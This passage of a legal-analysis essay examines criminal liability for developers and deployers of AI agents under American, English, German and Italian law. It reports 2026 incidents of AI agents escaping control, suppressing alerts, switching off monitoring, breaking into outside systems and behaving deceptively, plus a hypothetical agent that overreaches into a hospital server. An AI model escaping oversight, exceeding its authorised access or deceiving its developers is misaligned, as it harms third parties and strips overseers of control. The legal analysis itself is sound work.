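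California also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state may not need to prove which in a civil case, but the difference could decide the verdict in a criminal one. Someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless, while someone who misses it is at worst negligent.

OpenAI allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the company could hardly dismiss what happened in July as a freak event. However, the total alone doesn't establish what OpenAI foresaw when it ran the July tests. A court would need to know how many of those incidents came before the July tests, how serious they were and when the company discovered each one. Without the number of tests, it's also impossible to tell how often the agents fail.

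California lists other incidents, including, according to Stanciuc, cases at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state also alleges that agents took data from Australian government websites, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

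OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The company also says it has notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

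Pusateri's answer may work as a plea for fairness, but it would be a poor defence to a charge of recklessness, because if every major lab has identified the problem, none of them can easily claim to have been unaware of it.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit and advocacy groups allege that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX all know that their systems do not consistently act as intended. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to Philadelphia's police, which they attribute to AI agents acting without human control. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that an earlier suit by the nonprofit LASST accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls that suit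 meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

### Can only the first company plead surprise?

Similar incidents at companies other than OpenAI soon became public. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN (August 2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported a similar case at Meta. The Indian Express (September 2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's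 AI*, reported that Google had confirmed that its models had done the same.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first organisation in such a series of incidents could say in its defence that it didn't know its agents could act like that, and that no organisation can say so after the second, third or fourth incident.

This argument has considerable merit. After OpenAI's announcement on July 21, a developer of advanced agents would have struggled to persuade a jury that nobody on its staff had thought of the possibility. Kajunju goes further and suggests that a repetition would be "at a minimum knowing", but a few break-ins among a very large number of runs support a charge of recklessness much better than one of knowledge, because they show that a break-in is possible, not that it is practically certain.

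It also matters when the incidents disclosed later took place. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures after OpenAI's, but a company that searches its old records after reading about a competitor's accident may find break-ins that happened before it. Nobody could have foreseen those earlier break-ins from news of what happened in July.

Even a company that knew what had happened at OpenAI might honestly have thought its own tests were safer. As Anthropic's cases illustrate, a developer that gives a model a hacking exercise foresees that the model will hack. But if the developer believes the exercise has no connection to the outside world, it may not foresee that the model will hack a real target. A warning from another laboratory gives the developer a reason to check for a connection, so failing to check looks more negligent. Recklessness, however, requires evidence that someone at least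 realised the connection might be open.

OpenAI may not be able to claim surprise either, even though its agents were the first publicly known to have carried out an attack of this kind. Its staff had seen agents get onto the internet in May and had found that they had taken over a server by early July. Those warnings came from OpenAI's own tests and were more specific than anything a competitor could have learned from the newspapers.

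Kajunju's argument is weakest against ordinary deployers. A small firm that buys an agent to restore backups may never have heard of ExploitGym. If it has, it can point out that OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards of a commercial product. The deployer in the hospital case can't say this, because it had read test results for its own agent and had removed the approval step, a safeguard much like the reviewing system missing from OpenAI's tests.

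### Acting on a warning

A developer that foresees overreach can also decide not to release the agent. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying its upcoming Astra model while the company reviewed its safety practices. The next month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

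These tests revealed a general tendency. OpenAI could not have used them to predict which customer's agent would go too far or whom it would harm, but they were specific enough for the company to make a decision. That makes it harder for a developer with similar results to argue that foresight at this level is too vague to act on. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway and somebody had died, prosecutors would probably have relied heavily on the test results.

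The decision came after the attack, so it can't show what OpenAI foresaw in early July. OpenAI continued the Astra line after the decision, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Investigations so far

By early December 2026, no criminal charge over the Hugging Face attack was publicly known, and no criminal investigation had been confirmed. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment in July. That is little evidence either way, because the FBI often declines to comment whether or not it is investigating.

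Most of the known official action is civil or political. *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine possible breaches of consumer protection law. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". He was using the word in its everyday sense and did not have to prove what those leaders were aware of.

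Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The department brings both criminal prosecutions and civil suits, and a subpoena alone doesn't show which it is considering.

According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, fifteen state attorneys general have also written to OpenAI, arguing that it may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. They told the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it can show that such testing is safe. If OpenAI's agents cause a similar disaster in a similar test, a prosecutor could use the letter as evidence that the company had been warned.

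The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents. California had already served a subpoena in September as part of a formal investigation, which the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's documents could matter more to a criminal case than anything published so far, especially if they include the messages on-call staff exchanged on June 27 when they decided to let the evaluation continue.

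## When is releasing a poorly controllable agent reckless?

Taking a foreseen risk is reckless only when the person had no good enough reason to take it. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die during surgery, and haulage firms know that their lorries will sometimes kill people, but both can carry on without committing a crime. The deployer in the hospital case had read the test results, so the trial would mostly be about how large the risk was and whether saving time justified it.

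### The American and English tests

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant is reckless if he notices a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, and if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his situation. Recklessness lies between negligence, where the defendant fails to notice the risk, and knowledge, where he is aware that the harm is practically certain.

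English law takes its test for recklessness from *R v G*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2003. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop. The fire spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage. The boys had expected the papers to burn themselves out, but that was no defence under the rule at the time, because anyone who gave no thought to an obvious risk counted as reckless.

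The judges abandoned that rule and quashed the convictions. *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, a survey by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, quotes Lord Bingham's view that it is "neither moral nor just" to convict a defendant because somebody else would have seen the danger. An English defendant is now reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him.

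| Element | *Model Penal Code* | *R v G* | The hospital case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | The defendant consciously disregards the risk | The defendant is aware of the risk | The deployer had read the test results |
| Size of the risk | Substantial | No fixed minimum | 3 harmful incidents in 100,000 tasks, with no figure for deaths |
| Justification | The risk is unjustifiable | Taking the risk is unreasonable | The deployer removed the approval step to save time |
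| Departure from normal conduct | Gross | No separate requirement | Depends partly on what other deployers do |

The tests differ most over the size of the risk. English judges have described the necessary risk as significant, obvious, likely or possible, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, and they treat its size as part of the general judgment of what was reasonable. American prosecutors have to prove that the risk was substantial, but the harm need not be more likely than not. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a skier had come down a slope too fast to control himself and killed another skier. A lower court held that a death had to be more likely than not, but the Colorado Supreme Court disagreed and allowed a reckless manslaughter charge.

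An English jury must judge a defendant's decision on the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. If the deployer honestly thought that the client's network had no connection to anyone else's, releasing the agent was reckless only if it was unreasonable even on that assumption. Parts of the test remain unsettled. In *R v BCZ* (2025), a father said he had meant to discipline his son, not to hurt him. The Court of Appeal found his conviction unsafe because the jury had been misdirected on the law. According to Red Lion Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, the court declined to rule on how courts should interpret recklessness in *R v G*.

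### Trusting that nothing will happen

German law has no category between intention and negligence, so its courts have to divide these cases differently. A defendant who recognised that somebody might die and accepted it has killed intentionally, with what lawyers call *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent. If the defendant recognised the possibility but seriously trusted that it wouldn't happen, he or she was only consciously negligent. Intentional killing normally carries at least five years in prison, and negligent killing at most five.

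Italian courts made the same distinction in the case of Harald Espenhahn, who ran ThyssenKrupp's Italian subsidiary. In December 2007 a fire at the company's steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. Espenhahn had postponed spending on fire protection there because the plant was going to close. The trial court convicted him of intentional homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. The appeal court reduced the conviction to negligent homicide, and in 2014 Italy's highest criminal court agreed that he had not accepted the deaths. It said one important sign of acceptance is that the defendant would have gone ahead even if he had been certain of the result.

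The deployer in the hospital case would almost certainly have kept the approval step if it had known that a patient would die. A German or Italian court would therefore probably treat the deployer as consciously negligent. In England or America its optimism would be a much weaker defence, because a person who hopes a serious risk won't materialise is still aware of it. The jury would then consider whether the risk was worth taking.

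### How likely was the harm?

At the tested rate of 3 harmful incidents in 100,000 tasks, a single task has a 0.003% chance of harming an outside system. The chance grows with the number of tasks. If *p* is the chance of harm on one task, the chance that the task goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *N* tasks all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one harmful incident is whatever remains:

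1 − (1 − p)^N

| Tasks | Expected harmful incidents | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% |

The defence would point to the top row, since the agent was doing one job for one client when it entered the hospital's server. A prosecutor would reply that the deployer took the risk when it removed the approval step. If the deployer removed that step only for that night, the top row is a fair measure. If it changed the settings for all its clients, the right number is the total number of tasks it expected to run without approval.

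Three incidents are also very few for estimating a rate. Even if the tests were a fair sample of the agent's work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 100,000, which puts the chance of harm over 10,000 tasks between 6% and 58%. And if a human approved each action during the developer's tests, the tests are weak evidence of what the agent does without that approval.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. But agents built on the same model may all react in the same way to the same situation, and agents that communicate can copy one another, as hundreds of OpenAI's did in July 2026. Suppose the average rate stays the same, but agents work in groups of ten whose members always misbehave together. Then 100,000 tasks give only 10,000 independent chances of harm, and the chance of any harm falls from 95% to 26%, but each time harm happens there are ten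 incidents at once. Copying may also raise the average rate, because an agent that would have behaved well alone follows another's example, and tests of agents working alone wouldn't reveal that increase.

A manslaughter charge would depend on the chance of a death, which the tests did not measure. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmful incident in a thousand kills somebody. The chance of a death would then be about 0.03% over 10,000 tasks and 0.3% over 100,000. Because a death is so much worse than damage to a stranger's computers, a far smaller chance of it can be substantial. Even so, a jury might well find a 26% chance of such damage substantial and a 0.03% chance of killing somebody too small.

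### Near-certainty and the car makers

A deployer that runs a million tasks is practically certain to harm some outside system. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the deployer causes the harm knowingly under the *Model Penal Code*. The code's definition of conduct doesn't rule this out, because conduct can include a series of acts.

Nobody thinks that the directors of a car company should be tried for murder merely because they sold a great many ordinary cars, but the same reasoning would make them murderers. Under the code, knowingly causing a death is murder, and a company that sells millions of cars can be practically certain that some of them will be involved in the tens of thousands of deaths on American roads every year.

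In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons contrasts knowing that an activity will, statistically, injure somebody with knowing that a particular act will injure a particular victim. He argues that statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable, because otherwise people could become guilty of the gravest crimes just by doing more of something acceptable. A builder who runs a thousand careful sites is not more culpable than one who runs a single dangerous site, even though he may be surer that someone will die.

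Part of the explanation is also that society has decided cars are worth the deaths they cause, and that drivers make their own choices. A deployer can't rely much on either point. Legislators have licensed and regulated cars for a century, but nobody has made a comparable decision about agents that run without approval.

Simons's distinction still seems right for most deployers. They know that harm will happen somewhere, which is a good reason to charge them with recklessness but not with knowledge. Given the statistics, a large deployer cannot claim that it thought harm unlikely. A more specific warning would change the answer. If tests had shown that the agent always enters neighbouring servers when a backup fails, a deployer that started it on a failed backup would know that the agent was about to enter those servers.

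### Was the risk worth taking?

Hawaii copied the code's test of recklessness, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* concedes that it is impossible to define precisely which risks the criminal law should forbid. It quotes the code's drafters, who explained that even a substantial risk can be proper, such as when a surgeon attempts an operation that will probably kill the patient but is his only chance. The surgeon's patient runs the risk for his own benefit and has normally agreed to it, whereas the patient in the hospital case gained nothing from the deployer's haste and had never heard of its agent.

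According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, courts in New South Wales deciding whether someone was reckless may consider the social utility of the act, the size of the risk, the expense and inconvenience of reducing it, and any conflicting responsibilities. Where an act has no social utility, Australia's High Court accepts that ignoring even a bare possibility of harm is reckless. Its examples are a man who stuck a hay fork into a horse and another who tore out a gas meter to steal the money in it, causing a leak that injured someone asleep in the house. If the act has even slight utility, recklessness requires a real possibility of harm.

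Restoring backups is useful, but the deployer could have done that and kept the approval step, so it has to justify removing the step. Its best argument would be that approval takes too much staff time for the harm it prevents. If an employee needs five minutes to approve each task, approving 100,000 tasks takes more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of one person's work, and prevents about three harmful incidents. If the incidents in the tests were minor, such as a few deleted files that the owner could replace, a company might reasonably decide against requiring approval.

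That argument holds only if there was no cheaper safeguard. The deployer could probably have blocked the agent's connections to every system except the client's, which might have taken an afternoon and wouldn't have slowed the work. A jury may forgive a company for refusing an expensive precaution, but it will be less forgiving if the company also skipped a cheap one.

Industry practice matters mainly to whether a deployer grossly deviated from reasonable conduct. If most deployers run such agents without human approval, it's difficult to call one deployer's decision to do the same a gross deviation, though a common practice can still be unreasonable. In the American civil case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners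 liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A criminal court would probably be more reluctant to reach the same conclusion.

A warning counts against the defendant because it makes him aware of the danger and shows him what needs fixing. Removing a safeguard can look worse than never having had one. A company without an approval step may not have thought of it, but if a deployer removed one, someone there decided to do so and presumably knew what it was for. An email in which staff weighed the danger against the delay caused by the approval step proves they were aware of the danger, but it may also be the best evidence that the decision was reasonable.

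### What does a vague instruction show about its author?

Someone who wants a result but would rather not know how an agent gets it can set a goal and leave the method open. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can delegate this way. In their first study, 597 participants each watched ten rolls of a die and were paid one cent for each 1 reported, two cents for each 2 and so on, so they could make money by lying. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to report the rolls themselves and the rest to instruct a simple program to report them, using one of three methods.

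A second study of 801 people let the participants in the program groups choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Among those who delegated, the results were nearly the same:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
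| A program trained on examples | Chose a set of honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest reports | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figure for the dial needs some caution because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they chose the one setting, out of seven, that put accuracy first. But their main findings also held when they compared the reported rolls. They think vague controls make cheating feel less wrong because people can make a machine lie without telling it to.

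Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, far fewer than with the dial, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat slightly more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while AI models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out roughly 60% to 95%. Those models are now several generations old, so their rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the findings about the people giving the instructions are probably less outdated.

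A participant who turned the dial all the way to profit almost certainly intended lying, because that was the only way to earn more. Most business goals don't require wrongdoing, so a deployer that tells an agent to restore backups by morning probably imagines it using lawful means. The instruction becomes incriminating if the deployer knew that lawful means were unlikely to work, for example because its engineers had told it that nobody could finish by morning without a password they didn't have.

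In the hospital case, the deployer also told the agent to touch nothing else, which counts in the deployer's favour. The most effective guardrail in the experiments was a similar instruction, added to the end of the user's instructions, that explicitly banned the particular wrong. It reduced cheating considerably but usually didn't eliminate it. Those experiments measured obedience to dishonest requests, not overreach. Even so, a deployer that has read that its agent sometimes exceeds its instructions can't reasonably rely on another instruction to prevent this.

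### Dogs that their keepers could not control

The closest precedent for releasing something dangerous that makes its own choices is probably the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two dogs, Bane and Hera, with a combined weight of more than 240 pounds, in a San Francisco flat. On January 26, 2001, Knoller was bringing Bane back from the roof when, by her account, he dragged her across the lobby towards a neighbour, Diane Whipple. The dogs killed Whipple.

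The couple had plenty of warning. The dogs' previous keeper told them that she was worried about the animals and that Hera should be shot. A vet wrote to Knoller that the dogs had no training and would be a liability in any household. In less than nine months, the dogs ran out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. One of them bit Whipple's hand the month before she died, and Bane injured Noel's finger so badly that he needed surgery. A trainer recommended training and neighbours suggested a muzzle, but the couple ignored them. Knoller had admitted in a letter that she wasn't strong enough to handle Bane.

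At her trial, Knoller called the attack a "totally bizarre event" that nobody could have anticipated. The jury convicted both defendants of involuntary manslaughter and of owning a mischievous animal that kills someone. It convicted only Knoller of second-degree murder. The trial judge sentenced each to four years for manslaughter but ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he was not satisfied that Knoller knew a death was highly probable. An appeal court reversed his order and held that awareness of a risk of serious injury could be enough for murder.

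The Supreme Court of California thought the trial judge had set the standard too high and the appeal court had set it too low. Murder without an intent to kill requires the defendant to know that her conduct endangers human life and to consciously disregard the danger. She doesn't have to think death is probable, but knowing that somebody may be badly hurt is not enough. The court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider. According to Casebriefs' *People v Knoller*, the murder conviction survived, with a sentence of 15 years to life. In England, Knoller's conduct could not have been murder, because murder there requires an intent to kill or to cause really serious harm.

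Noel wasn't in the building's hallway when Whipple died, but he was still guilty of manslaughter. Absence likewise wouldn't protect a manager who removes the approval step and goes home for the night. The difference in the charges is more troubling. The trial judge considered Noel more culpable than his wife, Knoller, because he knew she couldn't control the dogs and left her to take them out. The Supreme Court of California nevertheless accepted the heavier charge against Knoller, whose decision to take Bane out unmuzzled was the immediate cause of the death. By the same logic, the engineer who starts the agent could face a graver charge than the manager who made it dangerous.

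On these facts, a murder charge against the deployer would almost certainly fail. Bane and Hera had already attacked people, so the earlier incidents were less serious versions of the harm that eventually happened. Damage to a server is a different kind of harm from a death, and nothing in the developer's tests showed a danger to life. The two dogs also caused about 30 incidents in less than nine months, a far higher rate than the agent's 3 in 100,000 tasks. Knoller gained nothing from leaving the muzzle off, whereas the deployer saved time on useful work.

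Unlike a dog owner, a developer designs its agent. It can also retrain the agent or keep it in the laboratory. A developer whose agents had repeatedly escaped its control, as California alleges of OpenAI's, would be closer to Knoller's position, though a murder charge would still require someone who knew that lives were in danger. Prosecutors couldn't use California's special offence for owners of dangerous animals, because no court could extend it to software.

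### Offences that require no harm

Murder and manslaughter charges require a death, so they don't apply to a deployer that takes the same risk but happens to kill no one. Reckless endangerment, under section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, is broader. It applies to anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. Nobody has to be hurt, and the prosecutor doesn't have to identify a victim. The offence would cover a deployer that knowingly let an unreliable agent adjust ventilators in an intensive care ward, even if no patient was harmed.

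The maintenance agent is a harder case. The prosecutor would no longer have to prove that the deployer caused a death, but would still have to prove a danger to people and the deployer's awareness of it. Section 211.2 makes this easier when a person knowingly points a firearm at somebody, because the court then presumes both recklessness and danger, even if he thought the gun was unloaded. Legislators could write a similar presumption for agents, perhaps one that applies to anyone who disables human approval on a system that can reach a hospital.

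Section 220.2 punishes people who recklessly risk a catastrophe. It lists explosions, fires, floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material, and any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Because damage alone can be enough, the section might cover an agent that could spread through thousands of companies' networks. But courts tend to interpret the general words at the end of a list in light of the specific examples before them. A judge may therefore doubt that the section covers a maintenance agent, though an agent that controls a dam or a chemical plant would be much easier to fit within it.

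The same section creates a further offence, a misdemeanour, for anyone who did or agreed to an act that threatens a catastrophe and then knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable measures against it. A manager who learned that the agent was spreading from one hospital to the next, and let it run to meet the deadline, might be guilty of this even if the original release had been reasonable.

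All three offences are misdemeanours in the code, with a maximum of a year in prison, although some states are harsher. Pennsylvania treats risking a catastrophe as a felony, with a maximum of seven years. England has no general offence of reckless endangerment. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 punishes people who damage property while reckless about endangering life, whether or not anyone is hurt. But altering data doesn't normally count as damage under the Act, so the offence would fit a runaway warehouse robot better than the maintenance agent.

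These offences are also hard to enforce, because people seldom report a risk that caused no harm. AI agents may be a partial exception. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A deployer's logs could show how often its agent nearly caused a disaster, and the agent's settings would show when somebody removed the approval step.

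## What if the developer did not notice the risk, or chose not to look?

The deployer in the hospital case had read the developer's test results. Suppose instead that the developer never checked whether its agent harmed outside systems, or that it ran the tests but nobody opened the results before the release. The agent behaves as before, and the patient dies.

A charge of recklessness looks difficult here because it requires awareness of the risk. The prosecutor can instead argue that the developer should have noticed the risk, which is negligence, or that it deliberately avoided noticing, which is wilful blindness.

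### When carelessness is a crime

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is negligent if he should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and his failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, point out that negligence requires the same risk as recklessness. If the tests a developer did not run would have shown a risk too small to convict a developer that knew about it, that risk is also too small to convict one that didn't.

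Open Casebook, a library of free law textbooks, uses *People v. Cabrera* (2008) to show how careless someone must be to be criminally negligent. A teenager took a bend well above the speed limit and crashed, killing three passengers. New York's highest court reversed his convictions for criminally negligent homicide because speeding alone was not blameworthy enough. A developer that only skipped a test might argue that this was not blameworthy enough either.

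Most serious crimes require more than negligence, with homicide the main exception. The Model Penal Code's homicide article, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, makes a negligent killing a felony one grade below reckless manslaughter.

| What the agent caused | Is negligence enough under the *Model Penal Code*? | Is it enough in England and Wales? |
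| --- | --- | --- |
| A death | Yes: negligent homicide, up to five years in prison | Yes, if gross: manslaughter, up to life |
| An injury | Only if the defendant used a deadly weapon | There is no general offence |
| Damage | Only to physical property, by fire, explosives or similar means | No: the prosecutor must prove intent or recklessness |

A person cannot commit unauthorised access through carelessness either. If the patient had survived, a developer that never tested its agent would probably have committed none of these crimes.

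### The optometrist who missed the swelling

The English offence takes its modern form from *R v Adomako* (1994), in which an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The CPS's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, lists what a prosecutor has to prove:

1. The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
2. The defendant negligently breached it.
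3. It was reasonably foreseeable that the breach gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death.
4. The breach caused the death.
5. The breach was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

Even the duty is uncertain here, because no English court has decided whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger such as the patient. The last requirement is also hard to meet. The CPS quotes a judge's direction that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough". But the third requirement gives the developer of an untested agent its best defence.

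*Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017), a Court of Appeal case, concerned an optometrist at a Boots shop in Ipswich. In February 2012, Rose gave a seven-year-old boy, Vincent Barker, a routine eye test. Optometrists have a statutory duty to examine the back of the eye. A colleague had already photographed Vincent's eyes, and the pictures, stored on the shop's computer, showed a swollen optic nerve. Any competent optometrist who saw it would have referred him urgently to a hospital. Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later, Vincent died from a build-up of fluid in his brain, which surgeons could have treated until the day he died.

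A jury convicted Rose of manslaughter. The appeal judges assumed that she had breached her duty but still quashed the conviction. They asked what a reasonable optometrist would have foreseen knowing what Rose knew at the time, not what she would have known after a proper examination. Vincent had no symptoms that pointed to a danger to his life. According to the CPS, the judges feared that otherwise any professional who left out a routine eye or blood test could be guilty of manslaughter if the test would have revealed something fatal.

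This greatly helps a developer that doesn't test, because a court can't convict it of manslaughter based on what the tests would have shown. A developer that has test results but hasn't read them is in almost the same position, since Vincent's photographs were also on the computer and the court did not treat Rose as if she had seen them.

The judges' concern is more persuasive for doctors and opticians than for AI companies. Rose saw one apparently healthy child at a routine appointment, whereas a developer may have months to test an agent before releasing it to thousands of customers. But the rule does not depend on how much time the defendant had.

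The Court of Appeal also applied the rule to a business owner, in *Mohammed Abdul Kuddus v The Queen* (2019). Megan Lee, who was 15, ordered a takeaway with the note "nuts, prawns". The manager saw the note, but nobody told Kuddus, the owner, who was cooking. The food contained peanut, and she died. Although the kitchen had no written procedures for allergens, the court quashed Kuddus's manslaughter conviction, because a person with his knowledge would have foreseen only a chance that a risk of death might arise.

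That is close to the position of a developer that releases an untested agent. The developer can foresee that tests might reveal something deadly, but English law requires more. The judgment does help prosecutors in one way, because the danger has to exist for the class of people to whom the defendant owed the duty. A developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by showing that a particular patient had seemed unlikely to die.

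### Dangers that need no test

The rule protects defendants who miss a hidden danger, but not those who miss an obvious one. In *Winterton v R* (2018), a labourer died when a trench about two metres deep collapsed on a building site. The trench had vertical, unsupported sides and was dug in ground known to be unstable. The site manager, Andrew Winterton, visited every day but said he had never seen it in that state. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, reasoning that he needed no special inspection to discover the danger and that the jury could have found that he knew about the trench or was wilfully blind to it.

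An untested agent may be an obvious danger or one that only investigation would reveal, depending on its job. If a developer lets one adjust ventilators in intensive care without any trials, everybody involved can see that a mistake may kill, and the lack of testing is part of what makes the danger obvious. An agent that restores backups is much more like Vincent's eye test, because someone has to investigate to discover the threat to life.

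The break-ins of 2026 weaken this defence only a little. Reasonable developers now know that advanced agents can enter other people's systems, and a court can take that into account without imagining what tests would have shown. But a recognisable risk of something serious is not enough to establish a recognisable risk of death, so even the original deployer, which had read the test results, might be acquitted of manslaughter in England.

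American law may be less likely to excuse ignorance that the defendant brought on himself. The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary describes negligence as creating a risk that the defendant would have noticed had he not grossly departed from the proper standard of care. On that reading, failing to test could itself be the gross departure. The defence would answer that the *Model Penal Code* requires a defendant's failure to be judged in light of "the circumstances known to him", and that nothing the developer knew suggested a risk to a hospital.

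### Choosing not to know

Someone who avoids a fact on purpose is in a different position from someone who fails to notice it. The best-known American definition of wilful blindness comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found no problem, but the Court still treated the manufacturer as if it had known about SEB's patent.

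In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for willful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Arner (2011), in *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, notes that a lower court's looser standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", was not enough. The case was civil, but the justices borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. A developer would be in a similar position if it hired an outside auditor and hid from the auditor that the agent could connect to the internet.

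The *Model Penal Code* is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it does not require deliberate avoidance. Under the code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Simons (2022) points out that some courts do not require deliberate avoidance either. English judges reach a similar result by drawing inferences from the evidence. In *Westminster CC v Croyalgrange Ltd* (1986), which *Knowledge by Any Other Name* calls the leading English authority, the House of Lords accepted that a court may infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately shut his eyes to the obvious.

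These doctrines have a limited effect in the case of the hospital death. Suppose a manager leaves the test results unopened because an engineer has warned him that he won't like them. If a court treats him as having read them, it treats him as knowing that the agent sometimes harms outside systems, but not that a patient will die.

A developer who chooses not to look may be reckless even without the doctrine of wilful blindness, because he may already be aware of a risk. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent harms an outside system once in every thousand tasks, then as far as he knows each task carries a risk of at least one in ten thousand. For manslaughter, the English cases also require the danger of death to be obvious, which a remote possibility isn't. Wilful blindness matters most for offences that require knowledge, such as knowingly telling a customer or an official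 something false about the agent's safety.

Courts usually justify treating wilful ignorance as knowledge by saying that the two are equally culpable. Alexander Sarch argued in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) that this claim covers too many people, and in an excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) he asks for a better explanation. In his view, wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only when the person had a duty to investigate reasonably and breached it in a sufficiently culpable way.

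A developer that suspects a test will go badly may still behave decently if it postpones the test to repair a more urgent fault. But if it cancels the test to avoid creating a damaging document, then releases the agent to hospitals, it seems about as culpable as if it had the document.

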